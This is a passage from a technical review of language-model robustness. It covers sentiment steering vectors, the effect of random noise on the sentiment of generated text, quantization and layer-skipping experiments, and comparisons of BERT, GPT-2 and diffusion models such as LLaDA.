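**v** = (mean state for positive texts) − (mean state for negative texts)

Features that the two groups share largely cancel, but any systematic difference besides sentiment also stays in **v**. If the positive texts are more often about food, the direction will partly represent food. This risk is greater with few examples. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, "Anger" and "Calm".

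In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used 224 short passages about positive states such as contentment and 224 about negative ones such as dread. They also removed from **v** the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages varied most. They set the length of the push as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state. A fraction of 0.3 turns the state by about 17 degrees if the push is perpendicular to it.

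### Two earlier ways to control GPT-2

Brown, Wingate and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces*, trained a second network to choose the perturbation. This network read GPT-2's hidden states from two layers over a window of 10 to 15 tokens and produced a vector to add to each of them. GPT-2 then ran again with these additions. Training balanced three aims:

- A classifier that read the hidden states rewarded changes that produced the desired property.
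- A discriminator learned to tell altered hidden states from natural ones, and the second network lost points when it succeeded.
- A further penalty grew with the squared distance between the altered and original states.

When the target was the word "cat", it appeared in 48.8% of the altered texts and in none of the unmodified ones. People rated the fluency of the altered texts at 3.39 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for unmodified GPT-2. In another test, the method reduced the share of texts with offensive terms from 28.4% to 17.6%. Fluency was 2.94 with the method and 2.91 without it.

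Perturbation therefore seems to reduce fluency only slightly, but the standard of comparison was low. GPT-2 always picked the most probable token after a very short prompt, which often produces poor text even without perturbation. The ratings also varied between sessions. A baseline that left the text essentially unchanged scored 4.14 in the "cat" test, and Brown and colleagues attribute such gaps to variability in human ratings. One failed output kept repeating "I'm not a dog".

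Brown and colleagues list sentiment among the properties that such a network could control, but they tested the network on particular words, offensive terms and word length. Their results show that learned perturbations can change what GPT-2 writes about, but only suggest that the same would work for sentiment.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, did try to control sentiment, using vectors that GPT-2 already contains. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed "value vectors":

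MLP(*h*) = *m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + *m*₃**v**₃ + …

The weights *m* depend on the input. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. Geva and colleagues searched for vectors that promote positive words such as "superb" and "delicious", or negative words such as "terrible" and "boring". They picked one vector for each polarity and added similar ones, for a total of five or six. To activate a vector, they set its weight to that of the most active vector in the same layer and held it at that value throughout the text.

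They then had GPT-2 continue sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews. After "We went on a weeknight. Place was", the unmodified model generated "packed. We had to wait for the bus". With the positive vectors it generated "good, good food, good staff, good people", and with the negative ones "too far for us to get lost. We were". Geva and colleagues show four such prompts, with continuations of ten tokens, and report no scores for sentiment or fluency. The positive vectors clearly made the text more positive, but that continuation is also repetitive, and the negative one barely makes sense.

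### How strong can steering be before the text suffers?

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) measured emotion and text quality at eight steering strengths. They computed a vector for each of six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and added the vector, multiplied by the strength λ, at every layer of a Llama-3-8B variant. A group of 190 people rated each text from 0 to 7 on the emotions in it and on how easy it was to understand. The last column of the table compares their emotion ratings with an automatic emotion classifier's scores across the eight strengths.

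| Target emotion | Rating at λ = 0 | Rating at λ = 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.99 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.97 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.16 |

Comprehensibility began to decline when λ reached about 0.15, slightly for joy and sadness but steeply for disgust and surprise. Steering towards surprise therefore made the text harder to understand without making it more surprising. Joy peaked at 4.63 at λ = 0.30, so steering too strongly may also weaken the intended effect.

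A λ of 0.15 is a larger perturbation than it sounds, because it is applied at every layer. If the vectors at all 32 layers had the same length and direction, they would add up to 4.8 times the difference between the average states. Each point on the curves is based on only 19 texts, one per prompt, so the curves are also less precise than the use of 190 raters might suggest. More raters can't make up for an unusual set of texts.

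Berg and Kaiser looked for the strongest steering they could apply at the middle layer of each of seven models while meeting two conditions. At least 75% of the generated texts had to pass simple checks for length, repetition and vocabulary, and the sentiment had to shift detectably when the model reread the text without steering. The limit was 0.15 of the typical length of the hidden-state vector for Gemma-3-27B, 0.30 for OLMo-2-32B and three Qwen models, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 for Mistral-Small-24B. These limits allow for considerable damage, since up to a quarter of the texts could fail the checks, and the checks would miss text that was fluent but made no sense.

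Mistral-Small-24B tolerated the largest relative push here, but it had the lowest limit for Gaussian noise in the experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues. Although the two perturbations are quite different, Mistral's high relative tolerance fits the idea that its low noise limit was mostly due to the small scale of its activations.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found a trade-off between steering strength and text quality. Strong vectors could make text express an emotion or personality trait more effectively than a written instruction could, but they clearly reduced the text's quality, whereas instructions kept it high.

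*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steered Gemma-2 2B towards fear and sadness, attributes the damage to hidden states drifting from natural ones in length or direction. It reports that corrections such as restoring the original length consistently help. But length can't be the whole problem. As the strength α grows, *h* + α**v** points more and more along **v**, and normalisation discards its length. If every token gets the same push, later layers then receive almost the same vector whatever the text is about. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for the next-token probabilities.

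Steering is much worse at hitting a precise level of sentiment. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) had models replace one sentence of a story or review with a new one that matched a random target sentiment between −1 and 1. With steering, the correlation between the target and the resulting sentiment was never above 0.18, and the average error was 0.53 to 0.56. If the targets were spread evenly over the scale, a model that wrote a neutral sentence every time would have an average error of 0.5. In one Llama model, the steered sentences had a perplexity of 221, compared with 78 for the originals.

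The steered models had at most three billion parameters, and the smaller ones also did poorly when given written instructions. On stories, Gemma2-2B had a correlation of 0.15 when prompted and 0.18 when steered. But a model with 395 million parameters that Masoudian and colleagues trained for the task reached 0.79, so the task was feasible. Steering can shift the average tone of many texts without giving fine control over a single sentence.

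### Does random noise shift sentiment?

The closest evidence comes from control conditions in steering experiments, which usually add one fixed random vector instead of fresh noise at each token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* found that random vectors changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than an anger vector of similar length did. Yet the random vectors did not seem to change the character of the completions, which were read but not scored for sentiment.

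*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closer to measuring sentiment. It counts words of pain and negative self-evaluation in Llama-3.1-8B's completions of ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", and includes a random direction as a control. But ten completions are too few to reveal a small shift. Even if none contained a negative word, the true share of completions with one could be as high as 28%.

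Berg and Kaiser tested random directions more thoroughly but measured a different outcome. They had a model describe two meaningless "zones", applied a perturbation for only one of them, and then had the model choose which zone to continue in. Random directions had small effects on this choice, centred near zero, while the sentiment direction had a robust effect in five of the seven models.

Geometry suggests the same result for sentiment, since only about 1/64 of the noise's length falls along any one direction in a hidden state with 4,096 entries. The noise is also equally likely to push towards positive or negative sentiment, so its direct effects tend to cancel over many tokens.

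They need not cancel completely. Let *S*(*h*) be the average sentiment of the texts that a model would write from hidden state *h*. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, the average change in sentiment is approximately

(σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of *S* over all entries of *h*)

The first-derivative terms average to zero because every noise vector is as likely as its opposite. The second derivatives measure how unequal the responses to opposite pushes are. If a push one way raises sentiment by 0.3 and the opposite push lowers it by 0.2, choosing between them at random raises it by 0.05 on average. Doubling the noise quadruples this average change if the noise is small enough for the approximation to hold.

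Opposite perturbations of the same size can affect sentiment unequally. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested a "good news" direction on 50 neutral prompts in three small models. A positive push made 92 to 100% of prompts more positive, while a negative push of the same size made only 70 to 84% more negative. This doesn't show that random noise would make text more positive, because the average change in sentiment under random noise depends on the curvature in every direction, not just this one.

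In a check, Berg and Kaiser asked Gemma-3-27B whether its surroundings were indoor or outdoor. Without steering, it favoured "indoor" by 13.05 in log-probability. Steering towards "outdoor" reduced this to 2.71, but steering towards "indoor" also reduced it, to 6.92. The average drop of 8.2 was larger than the intended effect of direction, which was only 2.1 either way. Perturbation of any kind may weaken a strong preference.

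If sentiment behaves the same way, noise would make text more neutral. This could easily be mistaken for a negative shift, because unperturbed text is often somewhat positive. For example, the unsteered texts of Diallo and colleagues scored 2.57 for joy and at most 1.47 for any other emotion.

### How should a shift be measured?

The choice of sentiment classifier can affect sentiment scores more than the change under study. Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, had GPT-2 Large complete the phrase "The conspiracy theory is that" 5,000 times at each of three temperatures. They scored the completions from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) with three classifiers.

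| Classifier | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.974 | −0.942 | −0.887 |
| VADER | −0.556 | −0.527 | −0.486 |
| TextBlob | −0.112 | −0.033 | 0.017 |

At a temperature of 0.4, the classifiers disagreed by up to 0.86, while raising the temperature to 1.0 changed no classifier's average by more than 0.13. All three scored the text as less negative at the higher temperature, although the change for DistilBERT was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). An absolute score from one classifier therefore means little. Agreement on the direction of a change is useful evidence but not conclusive, because the classifiers may share a weakness. For example, text that is more random might contain fewer emotional words, and all three could score it as closer to neutral.

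Classifiers can also mistake one emotion for another. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, people rated the text much angrier, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just above 0.5. Word counts can also be misleading. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, five of the nine matches for negative words at one strength came from lists of options such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

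Damaged text can distort average sentiment scores. VADER scores text with a dictionary of emotional words and a set of rules, so it may give gibberish a neutral score and "good good good" a very positive one. Suppose stories average +0.6 without noise, and noise makes 22% of them collapse into text that scores 0. The average falls to 0.47 even if the tone of the other stories hasn't changed. Researchers should report the collapse rate and the sentiment of the intact texts alongside the overall average. A judge can also score coherence and sentiment separately, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for Berg and Kaiser. The average for intact texts can still be misleading if noise destroys sad stories more often than happy ones.

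An experimenter needs several unperturbed batches with different sampling seeds to tell a shift in sentiment from chance variation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two batches of 50 texts has a standard error of 0.1. Detecting a true shift of 0.05 with 80% probability would take almost 1,600 texts per condition. These figures assume that the texts are independent, but texts generated from the same prompt are not.

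The mean can also stay the same while the spread changes. One fixed random vector might make every text slightly more positive while another makes every text more negative, so that the average change over many vectors is zero. An experiment should therefore use many vectors and compare the average sentiment for each. Testing each vector together with its opposite separates the effect of direction from drift. Half the difference between their results is the effect of direction, and their average minus the sentiment of unperturbed text is the drift.

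*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends prompts without meaningful content, so that any emotion in the text comes from the perturbation rather than the prompt. For random noise, it would help to add clearly positive and clearly negative prompts. If noise only weakens tone, it should make the positive texts less positive and the negative ones less negative, whereas a shift towards either positive or negative sentiment would move both in the same direction.

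## Are GPT-style models more sensitive than BERT-style models?

There is no good evidence that bidirectional attention makes a model less sensitive to perturbation. In a 2023 comparison, rounding hurt GPT-2 much more than BERT, but the two models were tested on different tasks with different metrics. The ranking also changes with the type of perturbation.

### What differs besides attention

| | BERT | GPT-2 |
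|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict masked tokens from both sides | Predict the next token from earlier ones |
| Normalisation | After each attention or MLP step has added its output | Before each step, on a copy of the hidden state |
| Usual task | Classifying a text, after fine-tuning | Continuing a text |
| Usual measure | Accuracy | Perplexity |
| Generating text | Fills in and replaces tokens in any order | Writes from left to right without revising |

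The two models also have different tokenizers and training texts.

Any of these differences could change the measured sensitivity. The layer formula in the first section describes GPT-2, which normalises a copy of *h* but not the residual stream itself. BERT computes *h* ← Norm(*h* + Attention(*h*)), and does the same for the MLP, so its residual stream returns to a standard size after every step. Noise with the same σ at every layer therefore has a similar relative size throughout BERT, but not in GPT-2, whose residual stream generally grows with depth.

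The task matters because a BERT classifier picks one of a few labels for a whole text, whereas GPT-2 assigns probabilities to about 50,000 tokens at every position. A shift that changes many of GPT-2's predictions might leave nearly all of BERT's labels the same.

It isn't obvious whether bidirectional or causal attention should be more robust. Bidirectional attention can average out noise over the whole text, while the first few tokens in a causal model have little to average over. But bidirectional attention also spreads errors to earlier tokens.

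### Four-bit rounding in 2023

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding INT4 Quantization for Language Models*, rounded both the weights and the activations of BERT, GPT-2 and BART to four bits. BART has two parts: an encoder that reads a source text with bidirectional attention, and a decoder that writes from left to right while attending to the encoder's output. The rounding affected the inputs to all the linear layers, which are the matrix multiplications in the attention and MLP steps. It replaced each entry *x* with

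*S* · round(*x*/*S*)

where *S* is the spacing between neighbouring levels. For activations, *S* depends on the range of the entries in each token's vector. The perturbation therefore recurs at every layer and every token.

Wu and colleagues then retrained the models with the rounding switched on, so that the weights could adapt to the errors. They also used distillation, which trains the rounded model to reproduce the original model's output probabilities and internal states. They tuned the settings for each model and reported the best results. These are the results for the smaller version of each model:

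| Model | Dataset | Measure | Original | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | MNLI | Accuracy | 84.20 | 84.31 |
| BERT-base | QQP | Accuracy | 90.95 | 91.14 |
| BART-base | CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | 45.62 | 44.63 |
| BART-base | XSum | ROUGE-1 | 42.18 | 41.54 |
| GPT-2 | Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 19.31 | 22.17 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 21.02 | 27.28 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 17.46 | 21.75 |

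The task in MNLI is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it is to classify whether two questions mean the same thing. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in words between a generated summary and a reference summary. GPT-2's perplexity, for which lower is better, rose by 15 to 30% on all three datasets. A rounding scheme whose levels need not be centred on zero helped a little, but GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 was still 25.99.

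These results measure how well each model can adapt to rounding, not how sensitive it was beforehand. The difference can be large. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) rounded BERT to eight bits without retraining, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5 to 80.7. Retraining with distillation brought it back to 84.1. The two studies used different rounding schemes, but four-bit BERT would probably have looked much less robust without retraining.

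In GPT-2, most of the damage came from rounding the activations. When Wu and colleagues rounded only the weights to four bits, the retrained model almost matched the original. Rounding the weights to four bits and the activations to eight worked better than rounding both to four, but the perplexity was still far from the original's.

They tested three explanations for GPT-2's losses. One was the placement of normalisation, so they trained two versions of GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-103. Rounding raised perplexity from 18.76 to 20.46 with GPT-2's usual placement and from 19.46 to 21.73 with BERT's, so BERT's placement didn't protect the model.

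Pretraining seemed to matter more. The usual GPT-2, pretrained at large scale, went from 17.46 to 21.54, so it started out better than the model trained from scratch and ended up worse. Its activations also had a wider range, which makes *S* larger and the rounding coarser. But BERT was also pretrained, and Wu and colleagues compared ranges only between versions of GPT-2, so their result helps explain why GPT-2 did badly but not why BERT did well.

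For attention, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 with BART instead of BERT. They measured perplexity at each token position, using WikiText-2 for GPT-2 and news summaries for BART. Rounding raised GPT-2's perplexity by up to about 100 in the first tens of tokens and by about 2 later. BART's perplexity never rose by more than 2.5. They suggest that GPT-2's first tokens have little context to make up for the rounding errors, whereas BART always has access to the source text.

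This is plausible, but differences in perplexity exaggerate the problem at the start of a text, where perplexity is high even without rounding. A rise in perplexity from 400 to 500 adds 0.22 to the loss, the same as a rise from 20 to 25. BART also has a causal decoder, so its small drops in performance suggest that causal attention alone isn't the problem. Having a complete source text to attend to may help. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their analyses of GPT-2 may not be comprehensive and that better rounding settings might change the conclusions.

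### Does accuracy hide the damage?

The rise in GPT-2's perplexity from 21.02 to 27.28 means that the correct token became about 23% less probable on geometric average. If a BERT classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.90, the same relative drop would lower it to 0.69, and the label would still be the most probable one. BERT could therefore have changed as much as GPT-2 without losing any accuracy.

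Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. The retrained eight-bit BERT was 0.4 points less accurate than the original, but it gave a different label for 6% of the sentence pairs. At most 3.2% of the pairs went from right to wrong, in which case 2.8% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may have come from the retraining rather than the rounding, since fine-tuning the same model twice also gives somewhat different labels.

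Decoders also look robust when measured by accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared the original Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed versions. In its main comparison of six rounding schemes, accuracy changed by no more than 2% on seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues found that models are less certain when they are wrong, which helps explain why the switches cancel out even though there are more ways to get a multiple-choice question wrong than right. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's top answer led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One kind of four-bit rounding changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer to a four-choice question changes, it also has at least roughly a one-in-three chance of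 becoming right.

So the 2023 comparison can't separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the measure. It would help to know how much BERT's label probabilities moved, or how GPT-2 did on MNLI after the same rounding.

Total variation could be a common measure for both kinds of model. It is half the sum of |*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)| over the vocabulary, where *p* and *q* are the original and perturbed probabilities. Felicio (2026) studied 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 decoders in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. KL divergence was much harder to interpret across settings, because the same value could correspond to up to four times as many changed tokens in one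 model and corpus as in another.

One could compute total variation for BERT at masked positions and for GPT-2 at the next token. But Felicio tested only decoders, so the rule that total variation approximately equals the share of changed tokens may not hold for BERT.

### Four-bit decoders since 2023

GPT-2's failure turned out to come mainly from outliers, the very large entries described in the first section, rather than from a general limit on decoders. The hidden state in the earlier example has one entry of 55 and 4,095 others with an RMS of 0.5. If seven positive levels have to reach 55, they are 7.9 apart, and every entry smaller than 3.9 is rounded to zero, which deletes practically everything that varies with the text.

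Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *QuaRot* by rotating the vectors before rounding them. The rotation mixes the entries, so one outlier becomes many moderate values. A matching rotation elsewhere in the network undoes it, so without rounding the output would be the same. With all weights, activations and stored attention values at four bits, Llama 2 70B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. *APEX4* (2026) reports rises of 0.38 to 1.65 on the same dataset for ten Llama and Qwen2.5 models with four-bit weights and activations.

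GPT-2's perplexity rose by 6.26 on this dataset even after retraining. But the newer models are far larger and start from a lower perplexity, so better rounding may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, show why rotation helps. Without it, the largest entry in the vectors they rounded was typically 7 to 47 times the RMS, and four-bit activations made their models unusable. After a full rotation, the largest entry was 3.5 to 3.9 times the RMS. The four-bit rounding levels are then about half an RMS apart, and the typical rounding error is about 0.15 times the RMS.

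The kind of error matters as well as its size. In a separate test, they rounded the residual stream at a single layer and compared the effect with that of Gaussian noise of the same size. The noise did much less harm to abilities such as looking up a value earlier in the prompt. Rounding sets many small entries to zero at once, which removes part of the signal instead of adding random error to it. Rotating the activations first makes the rounding error behave much more like noise. Wu and colleagues didn't rotate the activations, so zeroed entries may have contributed to the damage in GPT-2, and the result may not predict how GPT-2 would respond to Gaussian noise.

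Incomplete rotation can make a decoder look fragile. In every layer of Qwen3-4B, the vector that enters the MLP's final matrix multiplication has a width that prevents QuaRot's code from rotating it as a whole. Rotating it in 19 blocks left outliers, and rounding only these vectors raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3. A full rotation roughly halved the model's loss of accuracy on trivia questions, from 11.2 to 6.0 points.

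Even with the best settings for each of four models, four-bit precision raised perplexity by 6 to 16% and lowered accuracy on questions that the models had to answer from memory by 10 to 23%. Most of the lost facts were rare ones, which have little influence on perplexity. Accuracy can therefore reveal more damage than perplexity does on a hard test of knowledge, and less on an easy classification task.

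### Rearranging the layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) applied the same perturbations to Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They skipped, repeated or rearranged the middle layers and left the first and last few unchanged. The table lists these perturbations from least to most harmful.

| Change to the middle layers | How it works | Result |
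|---|---|---|
| Parallel, looped three times | All layers process the same input, and their average output goes through them twice more | Smallest decline in both models |
| Random order | The layers run in a shuffled order | Gradual decline |
| Reverse order | The last of the middle layers runs first | Gradual decline, somewhat worse than random order |
| Parallel, once | All layers process the same input, and the next layer receives their average output | Gradual decline, except for a steep one on maths problems |
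| Skipping | The hidden state bypasses the layers | Gradual decline, but worse than running them in the wrong order |
| Repeating | Copies of the centre layer replace all the others | Rapid decline to the level of guessing |

Both models therefore tolerated large changes to the middle layers, and the best and worst changes were the same for both. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent information in a common format but do different things with it. Repeating one layer is worse than skipping layers because each repetition pushes the hidden state further from what the later layers can use.

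Simple arithmetic may explain why looping helps. In Llama, each layer turns *h* into *h* + *f*(*h*), so the average output of *M* parallel layers is

*h* + (*f*₁(*h*) + *f*₂(*h*) + … + *f*_M(*h*))/*M*

When *M* layers run in parallel, each contributes only 1/*M* of its usual amount, so ten parallel layers together add about as much as one typical layer. Running them three times adds about three times as much, which fits the finding that the best number of loops for Llama was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers.

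Llama's performance declined most on mathematics and reasoning. In one example, the version with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50. BERT was not tested on these skills. Its tasks included judging grammar, sentiment and whether two sentences mean the same thing, so it might have done worse on problems that require several steps.

The experiments don't show which of the two models is more robust. Researchers normally fine-tune BERT for each task, and Sun and colleagues did this after rearranging its layers, so BERT had a chance to adapt and Llama did not. In another version, they trained only a new output layer, and BERT with looped parallel layers sometimes beat the unmodified BERT, which suggests that the unmodified version was a weak baseline. Llama's scores are also scaled so that guessing gets 0 and the full model gets 1, whereas BERT's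 are plain averages of task scores, on which guessing scores above 0. Given these differences, a shallower curve for BERT would be weak evidence that it is more robust.

Pythia-6.9B, another causal model, was less robust than Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, especially when the layers ran in a different order. Models with the same kind of attention can evidently differ a good deal, so testing one model of each kind isn't enough to compare the two kinds.

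### Why did GPT-2 come out ahead on altered text?

Changing the input text gave the opposite ranking from rounding. Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5, an encoder-decoder model, on a set of language tasks and used versions of BERT that others had fine-tuned. They altered the test sentences in eight ways, such as dropping nouns, swapping words or changing characters. GPT-2 was the most robust overall, followed by T5 and then BERT.

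This comparison avoids one problem with the rounding study, because all three models did the same classification tasks. But it measures robustness as the score on altered text divided by the score on clean text, and GPT-2's clean scores were lower than BERT's on all nine tasks. In sentiment classification, for example, dropping nouns left GPT-2 with 93% of its clean score and BERT with 92%, but BERT was still more accurate on the altered text, at about 0.86 compared with 0.85.

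A model that does little better than guessing can look robust because its score has little room to fall. GPT-2's biggest advantage over BERT was on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. After character changes, GPT-2 kept 97% of its score and BERT kept 43%, leaving accuracies of about 0.70 and 0.36. Roughly two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" would score about 0.67, and always answering "no" about 0.33. GPT-2 may have kept answering "yes" most of the time, while BERT may have classified the garbled sentences as different. On another test, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, BERT was usually more robust than GPT-2.

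Some of the changes also alter the correct answer, as when dropping the first word makes a sentence in the grammar test ungrammatical.

A newer study, *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), finds a similar pattern in Bangla. It compares encoders with generative decoders at detecting events in text with spelling or speech-recognition errors. Encoders fine-tuned only on clean news did better than decoders on clean text, but their performance dropped more on noisy text. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text narrowed the gap considerably, so much of the difference may come from the encoders' fine-tuning data rather than their attention.

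Tokenization also complicates the comparison, because a misspelling can break a word into several unfamiliar pieces, and BERT and GPT-2 break words up differently. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) concludes that tokenization is a hidden variable in how language models respond to noise. The same typo may therefore perturb one model's input more than the other's.

The two rankings from 2023 are compatible. GPT-2's perplexity was sensitive to rounding errors at every layer, but the labels it predicted were fairly stable when the words changed. A model could easily have both properties, particularly as noise in the input and noise in the hidden states don't necessarily test the same ability.

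### Making BERT write

To compare how perturbation affects generated text, one first has to make BERT generate some. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, did so as follows:

1. Start with a sequence of 40 mask tokens.
2. Pick a position at random and mask it.
3. Have BERT compute the probabilities for that position from all the others.
4. Sample one of the 100 most probable tokens and put it there.
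5. Repeat many times from step 2.

This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. Wang and Cho compared the results with text from the original GPT of 2018, the predecessor of GPT-2, without perturbing either model:

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 10.1 | 9.4 | 40.0 |
| Perplexity under another model | 279 | 331 | 154 |
| Human rating of fluency, on a four-point scale | 2.65 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

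Even without noise, BERT's text was therefore much more diverse than GPT's and somewhat less fluent. If BERT's text were also more diverse when both models were perturbed, that would not be evidence that BERT is more sensitive. The right comparison is between the models' changes in score, each calculated as the score with noise minus the score without.

Even this may not be enough. Real sentences from Wikipedia had a Self-BLEU of 9.8, and sentences from novels 12.5, so BERT's text was already about as varied as human writing. GPT tended to produce generic sentences, so its text had far more room to become diverse. If noise lowered GPT's Self-BLEU by 15 points and BERT's by one, the difference might only reflect their starting points. Perplexity is also a flawed measure, because the model used to measure it was trained on Wikipedia. That model gave real sentences from novels a perplexity of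 314, higher than it gave BERT-base's text.

The amount of noise is also hard to match. GPT chooses each token once, whereas BERT may replace the same token many times. With 400 rounds of sampling for 40 positions, each position gets a new token ten times on average. Adding fresh noise in every round gives BERT more chances to choose a bad token, but later rounds can also replace it. The measured sensitivity could therefore depend as much on the number of rounds as on the model.

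### Matched pairs

A fair test needs two models that differ as little as possible. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to one billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture and training data and nearly the same training recipe. They differed mainly in their attention and training objective.

The encoders were better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at most generative tasks. On MNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, compared with 88.2 for a decoder with 400 million. Training a model for a further 50 billion tokens on the other objective did not remove these differences. Even a matched pair would therefore have different starting scores in an experiment on MNLI alone.

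In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models to compare masked-token prediction with next-token prediction. Predicting masked tokens generally gave better results on tasks that use a model's text representations, but models that had learned to predict the next token were more stable in fine-tuning. In perturbation studies that fine-tune their models, the training objective could therefore affect the results through fine-tuning as well as through the pretrained hidden states.

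Neither study perturbed hidden states, and there seems to be no published study that does this with matched encoders and decoders. The models by Weller and colleagues are public, so the experiment would be fairly simple. Without fine-tuning, one could add noise of the same relative size at the same depth to both models in a pair and compare the total variation in their predictions for the same words.

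The encoder would still use the words on both sides of the gap, so it would often predict the answer with more confidence, and the same shift in its logits would then change the probabilities less. Comparing only words that both models predict with similar confidence would reduce this problem. Hiding all the later words from the encoder would remove its advantage more directly, but encoders are normally trained on text with only some words masked, so this input would itself be unlike their training data.

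## Are diffusion language models less sensitive than autoregressive ones?

LLaDA, a large diffusion model trained from scratch, tolerates several kinds of perturbation better than the autoregressive models researchers have compared it with. Dream, a diffusion model made by retraining an autoregressive one, usually shows no such advantage. This suggests that training history matters more than whether attention runs in both directions, but nearly all the evidence at large scale comes from LLaDA. The studies skip layers, alter weights or corrupt the input, and none compares how the two kinds of model respond to noise added directly to their hidden states.

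### How a diffusion model writes

BERT and GPT-2 are hard to compare partly because BERT was never meant to write. Diffusion language models also use bidirectional attention, but writing is their main purpose. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, which has eight billion parameters, by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a masking rate *t* at random between 0 and 1.
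2. Replace each token of a text with a mask, with probability *t*.
3. Have the model predict all the masked tokens from the visible ones.
4. Add up −log *p* over the masked tokens, where *p* is the probability of the correct token, and divide by *t*.

The division makes up for the smaller number of masked tokens when *t* is low. BERT's training masks a fixed share of tokens, whereas LLaDA also learns from texts that are almost entirely masked, like those it starts from when generating.

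To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a chosen number of masks, say 256. It predicts every masked token at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and turns the rest back into masks. It repeats this until no masks are left. With 128 rounds, it keeps two tokens per round on average. LLaDA often works in blocks of 32 tokens and finishes one block before starting the next, so it writes partly from left to right.

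The prompt never changes during this process. Tokens the model has already kept normally stay fixed too (*DLLMQuant*, 2025). *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes an extension that can mask a kept token again and correct it, but LLaDA's usual procedure doesn't include this.

LLaDA and Llama 3 8B have nearly the same architecture, with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, and both can write answers to the same questions, so comparing them avoids the biggest problems with comparing BERT and GPT-2. But LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. LLaDA also recomputes the hidden states of the whole text in every round, so a perturbation can affect the same token many times. An autoregressive model normally processes each token once and stores what later tokens need.

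### Skipping layers

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after each layer of LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5. They then skipped the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Percentages are relative to the full model's score.

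| Layers skipped | LLaDA | Dream, base | Dream, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.75 (95%) | 0.75 (101%) | 0.73 (91%) | 0.51 (82%) |
| 4 | 0.74 (94%) | 0.50 (68%) | 0.14 (18%) | 0.26 (42%) |
| 6 | 0.74 (94%) | 0.16 (22%) | 0.03 (4%) | 0.04 (6%) |

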